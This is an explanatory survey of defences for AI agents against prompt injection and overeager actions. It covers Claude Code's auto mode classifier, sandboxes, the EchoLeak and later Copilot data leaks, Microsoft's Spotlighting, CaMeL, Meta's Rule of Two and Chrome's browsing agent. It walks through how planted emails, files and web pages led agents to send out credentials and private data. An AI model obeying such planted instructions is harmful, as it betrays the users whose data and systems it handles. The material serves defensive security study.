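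Before the change in August, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

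| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

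The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because all of these commands should have been refused. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest in other ways.

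The study has several weaknesses besides being paid for by Anthropic, which sells the product. The testers weren't risking their own code, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. An engineer responsible for a company's database would probably check more carefully.

The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than real overeager actions. The classifier compares actions with the user's request, and a swapped-in command probably has little to do with that request. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The gap is still so wide that auto mode very likely beats an inattentive user, but the study can't show that it beats a careful one.

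Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. People may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

Anthropic's figure from the software company Gusto is less convincing. About 10% of sessions there included a block, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But false alarms alone could produce that figure, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one block.

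Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo held back others for a second test. The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test prompt injection, tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode, and with the permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack, the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

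The result is also weak evidence about new attacks. Ten attempts at one scenario are not ten different attacks, and even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample, a clean result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% among scenarios. Trajectory Labs' attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could study auto mode and adapt. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Johann Rehberger later reported a working attack outside the test set, and Anthropic replied that the classifier is a best-effort check, not a security guarantee.

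The same test gave a 5.83% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer the week before the results came out, and that the test left out both companies' browser safeguards.

### Judging actions or removing access

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another. But he points to the 11% of planted commands that it would have allowed, and he wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before testing, but the helper steals data. Running a helper is a normal part of setting up software, so he doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. He would rather find a productive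 way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Anthropic's own experience supports part of his argument. The company's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in February 2026, before auto mode existed, in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that a check based on the user's intentions can't catch an attack when the user gives the instruction, and that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have worked.

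*Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found a similar weakness in auto mode itself, which allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction came in the user's message. Anthropic now has rules that are supposed to block some actions even if the user asks for them, including sending secrets to outsiders. The classifier still has to recognise when such a rule applies.

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that people will use it. Someone has to configure a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, for each new thing the agent needs to do, and work that needs access to the wider network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Users who find this too much trouble may turn off every protection, whereas auto mode needs little setup. Anthropic presents it as protection for users where firmer limits aren't available, and still recommends that users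 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

This is a good reason to offer auto mode and, for many users, to make it the default. It doesn't weaken Willison's point about agents that handle valuable secrets, where one miss can be enough to expose them. Least privilege should come first for those agents.

### What a sandbox adds

Claude Code includes a sandbox for shell commands. By default, a sandboxed command can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder, and any folders the user adds, and it can connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces these limits on the command and any program it starts, so harmful code can't avoid them by running from a harmless-looking command. The sandbox can also reduce interruptions, because Claude Code doesn't have to ask permission for every command inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*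 reports 84% fewer permission requests in internal use.

The table compares the two protections on five kinds of harm, assuming the user has turned on the sandbox and kept its main restrictions.

| Harmful action | Auto mode's classifier | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting shared code on an approved server | Can block it, but may mistake a vague request for consent | Allows it |
| Hidden code sending a password to an unknown server | May miss it | Blocks the connection |
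| A shell command changing files elsewhere on the computer | Can block it | Blocks the change |
| Hidden code deleting the project's own files | May miss it | Allows it |
| Claude's editing tool damaging a project file | Usually doesn't check it | Doesn't cover it |

To undo damage to the project's own files, the user needs a backup or a saved version in Git that the agent can't delete. A trial run like Caper's could also catch hidden deletions before they become permanent.

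Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, so Claude's file tools and many connections to other services run outside it. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless an administrator has set it to stop instead. Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, unless a stricter setting prevents this. In auto mode the classifier decides whether to allow the rerun, so one wrong decision could let a harmful command past both the classifier and the sandbox.

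An attacker can also steal data through an approved address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran in a virtual machine that could connect to Anthropic's servers because it needed them to work. A security researcher found that a planted file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter approved the upload because it checked only that the destination was Anthropic. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that didn't carry the session's own credential.

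In current versions of auto mode, Claude lists the internet addresses that a sandboxed command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox allows connections to those addresses for that command only. The classifier can take the user's request into account, which a fixed list of allowed addresses can't do, and the sandbox still blocks any hidden code that tries to connect to any other address.

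Some companies add other limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer report published by Anthropic, describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who use deny rules to forbid commands that delete whole folders. Gusto sends traffic to outside tools through a proxy that restricts what agents can do with them. One Gusto engineer also leaves auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on live systems. At Garner Health, an engineering manager has told the classifier not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to contact other people on his behalf.

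## A leak through several defences: Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025

Stopping an agent from sending messages, as the manager at Garner Health did, closes only the most obvious way for data to leave. In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, couldn't send email on its own. Researchers at Aim Security still found that an outsider could use it to steal a company's private data by sending an employee one email. The employee only had to keep using Copilot as usual and didn't need to click on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft had three defences that should have stopped the attack.

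### Dates, severity and harm

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim produced a working demonstration of the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had made initial repairs by April and finished the fix in May. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 ("critical") on the standard scale for software flaws, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 ("high"). The two ratings differ less than they seem. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), both records describe an attack over the network that needs no account and no action by the user.

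Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports a stronger assurance from Microsoft, that no attacker had accessed sensitive data. Microsoft runs the service and can search its records, so its statements are some evidence. Customers were unlikely to notice an attack themselves, because they would have seen at most a broken link or image.

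Aim called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported. Willison (2025) pointed out that researchers had already shown similar leaks in a dozen products, but in those the user had to click on a link. Because EchoLeak needed no click, the victim lost that last chance to become suspicious before the data leaked.

### Three defences that failed in turn

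Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the mail and files that the employee can open, so an outsider's email can end up in its context. In Aim's demonstration, the email caused Copilot to put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer contacted that address automatically, which sent the details out, much as the image address did in the earlier email example.

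Microsoft's injection classifier was meant to recognise text containing instructions for Copilot before that text influenced the assistant, but it missed this email. Other software removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers so that no address carrying private data would reach the employee's screen, but it left this link in. A browser rule called a Content Security Policy limited where the page could load images and other content from. It should have stopped the page from sending data to an outsider's server, but the data still got out.

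These defences worked in different ways, so no single trick could have defeated them all, and they count as three real layers by the test suggested earlier. Aim's researchers got past them one at a time. A criminal could probably do the same by practising on their own Copilot subscription, where they could try again after each failure without alerting the intended victim.

The leak also depended on how Microsoft had built Copilot. In a single context, Copilot read mail from strangers, had access to private files, and could trigger a request to an outside server. Each of these capabilities is useful, but the theft required all three. Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta" and expects the same kind of leak wherever the three are combined. The Rule of Two turns much the same observation into a rule for designers.

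*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a second example, ShadowLeak, in OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research tool. Researchers connected the tool to a Gmail account and sent that account an email with hidden instructions. In repeated controlled tests, the tool found sensitive mail and sent the data to the attacker's address every time. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so a browser rule like Microsoft's would not have blocked it. The employer's monitoring software could have missed it too.

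### Which single limit would have been enough

Removing any one of the three ingredients would have prevented the leak or made it much less valuable, but removing some would make Copilot far less useful than removing others.

| Limit | Effect on EchoLeak | What employees would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep outsiders' mail out of answers that use internal files | The planted text never meets the private data | Answers that combine a customer's email with company records |
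| Keep sensitive files away from Copilot | The attacker gets only what remains, such as ordinary mail | Help with some of their most important documents |
| Display answers without contacting any outside server | The data has no automatic way out | Outside images in answers |
| Ask the employee before contacting an outside server | The employee can refuse | Time, and eventually attention |

Reddy and Gujral favour separating outside material from internal material. They argue that this separation would block EchoLeak, because Copilot would never use mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. They ran no experiments, but the reasoning is sound as long as the software enforces the separation before the model runs.

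The separation would be inconvenient, though. A saleswoman who asks whether a customer has accepted the latest offer needs both the customer's email and the company's price list. She could ask Copilot to include outside mail, but that might also bring in the planted email. To stay safe, Copilot would have to answer from the outside mail alone, and she would have to check the price list herself. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts, which lets companies decide whether the protection is worth the inconvenience.

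For the Copilot of early 2025, blocking every outside request from the display was the better choice. Most questions about work can be answered in text, and few employees would miss images from outside websites. The block would have to be complete, however. Microsoft's link removal and browser rule were both aimed at outgoing requests, but neither covered all of them. Even a complete block would not prevent all harm. A planted email could still make Copilot give a false answer, like the false bank account in the earlier example, and an employee could still copy a dangerous address into a browser by hand.

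Asking the employee to approve requests is a weaker defence. In EchoLeak, the display program made the request, so the approval prompt would have had to come from that program rather than Copilot. If prompts were frequent, employees would probably also start approving them without checking.

### Microsoft's layers, sorted by what they can guarantee

Microsoft (2025) described its general approach to indirect prompt injection in July, the month after the disclosure. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed but may not stop every instance, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even if the language model behaves unpredictably. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but nobody yet has a deterministic way to detect an injection.

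To make injections less likely to work, Microsoft writes careful system prompts and marks untrusted text with a technique it calls Spotlighting, which has three versions:

- Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the text. Because the marker is random, an attacker can't easily fake the end of the passage.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so "Please send the contract" might become "Please^send^the^contract".
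- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a standard code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

In each version, the system prompt tells the model how to recognise the marked text and not to follow instructions in it. Datamarking has an advantage over delimiting because it reminds the model of the text's source at every word. But a model can disregard any of these marks, so all three versions make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. They can also make the model worse at its task. For instance, a model that makes mistakes in decoding the text will write a poor summary.

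Microsoft offers Prompt Shields, a classifier trained to detect known injection techniques in several languages. When it flags text, the developer's own software has to block the text or take some other step. Security staff can also see these flags alongside other warnings from the company's systems, which may help them recognise a larger attack. Microsoft gives no miss rate for Prompt Shields. The company ran a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked injection defences, and released over 370,000 of their prompts for research. It has also developed TaskTracker, which looks for injections in a model's activations, much as Anthropic's probe looks for dangerous conversations.

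Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past all of this and designs its products so that a successful injection need not harm the customer. Copilot normally has the same access as its user, but a company can label sensitive files and forbid Copilot to summarise files with a certain label. Microsoft also blocks known ways of getting data out. Johann Rehberger, who later reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode, showed that images in an answer could leak data. Microsoft blocked that route and then certain untrusted links. Where neither approach is enough, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

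| Defence | Kind | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts and Spotlighting | Probabilistic | Whether the model follows the marked text anyway |
| Prompt Shields | Probabilistic | Whether the classifier recognises a new attack |
| Permissions and file labels | Deterministic | Whether somebody labelled the file correctly |
| Blocking known leak routes | Deterministic | Whether there is another route |
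| User consent | Deterministic pause, then human judgement | Whether the user notices anything wrong |

The right-hand column matters because two of the three defences that failed in EchoLeak were deterministic. The link filter and the browser rule followed fixed instructions that persuasion could not change. They failed because those instructions didn't cover everything Microsoft wanted to prevent. Microsoft's own definition allows for this, since it requires only that a deterministic defence stop a *particular* attack.

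The two kinds of defence also fail differently. A classifier that misses one email may catch a slightly different version, so an attacker can't be sure that any one attempt will work. A gap in a fixed rule lets the attack through every time until somebody closes it. But engineers who find the gap can close it completely, while retraining a classifier usually only improves the odds of catching an attack. This is a good reason to use both, and to concentrate testing on the fixed rules before anyone relies on them.

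In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced another probabilistic layer, a filter in its email security product, Defender for Office 365, that looks for injections before a message reaches the mailbox. Microsoft turned it on by default for customers with its more advanced security plans. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the product treats messages in which it detects an injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them. This keeps them from any assistant that reads the mailbox, including assistants from other companies.

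### The Copilot flaws of 2026

Researchers kept finding leaks in Copilot after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak. In March 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw, recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), and gave it the same one-sentence description as EchoLeak, an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) lists another from May, with a score of 7.5 and no user interaction needed. These short entries show that the same category of flaw recurred, but not whether the attacks followed the same steps as EchoLeak.

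Two more attacks started from a link the victim had to click, rather than from an email the victim received. The security company Varonis found SearchLeak, which could expose emails, security codes and files from the business version of Copilot. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Varonis called it critical, while Microsoft rated it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to act. In August, Varonis described a set of flaws called CoSnitch. Blake (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data*, says they appear to affect only the consumer version. Both attacks share the other two ingredients, private data and a way to send it to the attacker.

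The closest repetition of EchoLeak became public on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new zero-click leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by the same team, now at Cato Networks. As before, an outsider sent an email, Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary question, and private data left the company. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the three.

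The data left by a different route in each leak. One again used an image in Copilot's answer, and Microsoft's Bing servers passed the data on. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel. This is an uncomfortable result for Microsoft, which had said in 2025 that it responds to a reported leak by looking for variants of it.

Another leak went through Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files that Copilot created. Microsoft's servers process such files in the background, and in the tests the servers sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. The third leak used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave this sandbox. That would have been a deterministic defence, but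 the researchers sent data straight out of the sandbox. Microsoft gave that flaw a severity score of 8.6.

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. It had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft repaired the sandbox on 17 September, the file leak on 11 November and the Bing leak on 15 November. The last two repairs took about three months, compared with about four for EchoLeak. Until a flaw is repaired, customers depend on whatever other limits they have.

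Cato's researchers complain that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems and benefits from that conclusion, and the list of known flaws is growing partly because more people are looking for them. Cato's team also had AI agents analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next test, which makes flaws easier to find. But Microsoft confirmed the flaws by fixing them, and they have the same structure as the 2025 leak.

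They also change which limit looks best. Displaying answers without outside content would have stopped the Bing leak but not the leaks through files and the sandbox, which didn't go through the chat window. Each ability that Microsoft added to Copilot created another possible route for leaks that had to be blocked. Keeping outsiders' mail away from internal files would have stopped all three ReLeak attacks, but the saleswoman would have lost answers that combine the two. A narrower version would let Copilot read both but switch off file creation, code and outside requests whenever a stranger's email is in its context. She could then get her answer in plain text but couldn't have Copilot turn the customer's order into a spreadsheet.

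## Limits fixed before the model runs: CaMeL, the Rule of Two and Chrome

Copilot would be safer if it lost the ability to make outside requests whenever a stranger's email entered its context, even if nothing recognised the email as an attack. Other designs apply this idea more widely. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, fixes which tools an agent will use before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote. Meta's Agents Rule of Two restricts which abilities one agent may combine. Google's Chrome limits the sites its agent can act on and uses a second model to check each action.

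### A program written before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models. The planning model can use tools but reads only the user's request. The reading model handles emails, files and web pages but has no tools and can only return an answer.

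Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the paper's main example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planning model turns the request into a program in a restricted version of the Python language. In simplified form, it might look like this:

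```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the tools. The planning model never receives the notes, the address or the document.

Suppose an outsider at the meeting could edit the notes and has added two lines. The first tells the assistant to delete a folder of contracts. This fails, because the program has no step that deletes anything and the reading model can't add one. The second line gives the outsider's address as Bob's new one. The reading model may well return this false address, and the last step of the program would then use it. The outsider could also replace the document's name with that of a more valuable file.

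The planted text therefore can't change the five steps, but it can change two of the values they use, `name` and `address`. With the dual-LLM pattern alone, the outsider would receive the document.

Security researchers call the protection of the steps control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents as the requirement that everything the agent does must follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. A plan can include branches, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, add it to the calendar". Untrusted text can affect which branch runs, but it can't create a new one.

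### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL protects the exposed values by tagging each one with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so an address found in the notes keeps the notes' tag however the reading model words its answer. Computer scientists have studied this technique, called information-flow tracking, since the 1970s.

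Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use a simpler set of tags that makes the rule easy to see. A value can carry U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. When a step combines *x* and *y*, the result gets every tag that either of them had:

tag(result) = tag(*x*) ∪ tag(*y*).

A stranger's message is tagged {U} and the user's bank balance is tagged {S}, so a sentence that draws on both is tagged {U, S}. A payment tool can then reject any amount or recipient whose tags include U, and a tool that posts to a public website can reject anything whose tags include S.

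In CaMeL, the interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. The policy is a short function that takes the call and the tags of its arguments, then allows or refuses the call. A policy for `send_email` might require that the user has approved the recipient or that the recipient already has permission to read the document. The outsider's address fails both tests, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user, without involving a model in the decision.

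This policy can still allow some harm. If the outsider changes only the document's name, the policy may let Bob receive the wrong file, as long as he has permission to read it. A stricter policy could refuse every value that came from the notes, but it would also block the legitimate request, because Bob's real address came from the same notes and has the same tag as the false one.

### The cost in completed tasks

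Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks, which testers run with and without instructions planted in the data the agent reads. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare CaMeL's published results on GPT-4o with their own tests of the same model.

| | No defence | CaMeL | Filter on tool results |
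|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% | 74.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% | 69.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack it completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. The size of this gap is uncertain because the figures come from different studies and CaMeL's has a margin of error of about ten points. Under attack, CaMeL completed about as many tasks as the undefended agent, which the attacks often disrupted.

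CaMeL also used more computing. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' token counts, its median input was 1.8 times as long as with no defence, and its median output was 2.2 times as long. (Their text gives larger multiples, 2.82 and 2.73, which don't match these counts.) The means rose more, to 3.6 and 6.1 times the undefended figures, because some tasks needed far more tokens than the rest.

The filter, a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions, has the better figures, but its 0% was measured on a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers had another model adapt its attacks to the filter, some succeeded. In a separate test, they wrote an instruction in Braille, and the filter translated it into plain English and passed it on to the agent. CaMeL's protection of the program's steps doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, because the planning model never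 reads the attack.

AgentDojo's standard attacks have also become too easy to resist. *APPA* (2026) omits the benchmark because the newest models withstand those attacks without any defence. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a new defence works, though the benchmark can still be used to measure how much useful work the defence prevents.

In later reruns, CaMeL completed even fewer tasks. Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks on GPT-5.2 and a second model, MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of the tasks without policies, and 37.5% on both models with them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks across all four settings, while none of 629 attacks succeeded.

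In Garby and colleagues' tests, five of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies, and none did with them. One reason the measured gain was small is that in two-thirds of the test cases, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so a fixed program was enough to stop it. The policies matter in the remaining cases, such as when the user asks for a payment and the attacker only has to change the account number.

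*SPA* (2026), which describes a similar design, shows how information-flow checks cause the loss. Switching them on cut completed tasks from 53% to 29%. The share of runs whose plan reached execution fell from about 81% to 37%, typically because the checks blocked plans that passed untrusted data to a sensitive tool. Many of the blocked plans were doing what the user had asked.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, relaxes the rule by letting the planning model mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use when it writes the program. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

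### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't add steps to the program and that every tool call must pass a policy check, but not that the agent's answers are true. If the sales manager in the earlier email example asked for a summary, the reading model could still repeat the supplier's false bank account, and the program would display it as designed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes also checking the agent's output before the user sees it, but this would miss some falsehoods.

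A user's own request can also let an attacker control the agent. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, the planning model sometimes responded by writing a program that could carry out any instruction in the file. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded this way when the policies were off.

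Somebody has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools. A policy that is too loose will let attacks through even when the interpreter enforces it correctly. If it is too strict, constant requests for approval will lead to approval fatigue. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through himself.

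Information can also escape through a side channel, which reveals a secret without any message containing it. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and contacts a server that many times. Each request is harmless, but the server's log reveals the number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to show that, in a simple agent that works with private notes, the two-model split alone can leak the notes and CaMeL-style tags stop the leak. However, an attacker who can see refused requests and their contents may still learn what the notes say, so developers should be careful about who can read their error logs. Showing only the name of the refused tool is safe.

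Finally, the interpreter can contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss information carried by a step that doesn't run. In a simplified example, a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the marker never gets a secret tag even though it reveals that the balance is high. An outsider normally can't write this program, because the planning model writes it before reading anything untrusted. The flaw is still a good reason to want proofs about the interpreter, which Garby and colleagues provide for their own.

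### Plans that pass through several agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent hands work to another, even if each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. They asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

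The database agent and the coordinator followed their programs correctly. But the coordinator put the summary containing the planted instruction into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program with an extra step that sent the email.

The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends the trusted instruction and the untrusted data separately, much as a parameterised query does for a database. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction. On their extended version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and none with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is tiny on this benchmark, but an attacker who knows about the gap could target it every time.

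Nikolaou and colleagues address another weakness, which is that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Suppose a company's security agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after a manager approves. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL discovers this at the end, after the agent has done all the other work. CaMeLoT examines every possible path through the program before it starts, using a rule such as:

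on every path, always: disconnect(computer) ⇒ approved(computer).

If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows it to the planning model, which can add the missing step. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild an agent around its interpreter. A simpler approach is to look at what the agent can do and take something away. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

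- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should require human approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is similar but concerns data theft, while Meta's third property also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment.

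Meta gives an example of each pair. The last column adds a harm that the pair would still allow.

| Pair | Meta's example | Main restriction | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | User confirms every booking and payment | A fake review steers the user to a fraudulent hotel |
| A and C | Research assistant that browses and fills in forms | No private data or logged-in accounts | A web page gets it to send spam |
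| B and C | Coding agent with access to live systems | Reads only material from trusted authors | It deletes a database by mistake |

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam or an agent's own mistakes. It also classes misinformation in an answer as a less serious result of prompt injection. That is often fair, but the false bank account shows that misinformation can do serious harm. An assistant that reads outsiders' mail and the manager's private mail, but can't send or change anything, has only A and B, so it satisfies the rule. It can still give her the false account details and lead her to pay a thief.

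Developers can also miscount which of the three properties a product has. In early 2025, Copilot seemed to lack C because it couldn't send email, but the EchoLeak attack got data out anyway. To apply the rule correctly, a developer has to examine the whole product, including anything that loads an image or opens a link automatically.

An agent can switch from one permitted pair of properties to another during a session if the order is right. Meta's example is an agent that first searches the internet with no access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Communication has to stay off for the rest of the session, because any planted text from the web remains in the agent's context and could take effect as soon as communication was restored.

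Meta gives no test results for the Rule of Two, which rests on much the same reasoning as the trifecta. The rule is still a good first check on a design and takes little effort. As Meta says, it can't replace narrower permissions, because an agent with only two of the properties can still have far more access than its task needs.

### Chrome's browsing agent

A browser agent tends to need all three properties at once. It reads pages by strangers, works where the user may be logged in to email or a bank, and clicks and types. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google handles this. The planning model, a version of Gemini, reads web pages, and Google accepts that an injection may mislead it. Google therefore puts most of the protection around the model.

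A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planning model proposes and rejects any that don't serve the user's goal. Google based the critic partly on the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but none of the raw page content, so text planted in a page can't reach it directly.

Chrome also limits the agent to origins (roughly, websites identified by their addresses) that are relevant to the task. The design has two lists for each session, one of origins the agent may only read and one of origins where it may also click and type. A gating function, which doesn't see web content either, decides which origins go on each list.

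Suppose a user asks the agent to find a curry recipe and put the ingredients in a supermarket basket. The recipe page has an advertisement from another site and a reader's comment containing planted instructions. Under the full design, Chrome doesn't show the advertisement to the model, because its origin is unrelated to the task. The comment is part of the recipe site, so the planning model reads it.

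If the comment tells the agent to open the user's webmail, the gating function should block this, since a mail site is irrelevant to buying groceries. If the agent makes up a web address containing private information, a fixed check blocks it because the agent may visit only known, public addresses. But the comment might recommend an expensive brand of rice. The supermarket is on the list and rice is an ingredient, so the critic could reasonably approve. The user's best chance to notice is when the agent asks for confirmation before the purchase.

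The fixed limits here depend partly on learned checks. The browser enforces the lists of origins, but a variant of the critic decides whether the agent may navigate to a new origin. If it wrongly admits a site, the browser will enforce a list that includes that site. This is still better than relying on the critic alone, because the attacker has to get a site approved by a model that doesn't read the planted text, and the agent still can't reach any site that isn't admitted.

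Likewise, only some of Chrome's user confirmations are fixed in advance. Chrome uses a fixed list to decide which banking and medical sites require permission, and it asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before other important actions, such as sending a message. A separate classifier scans each page for injections while the agent works and can block actions that result from them.

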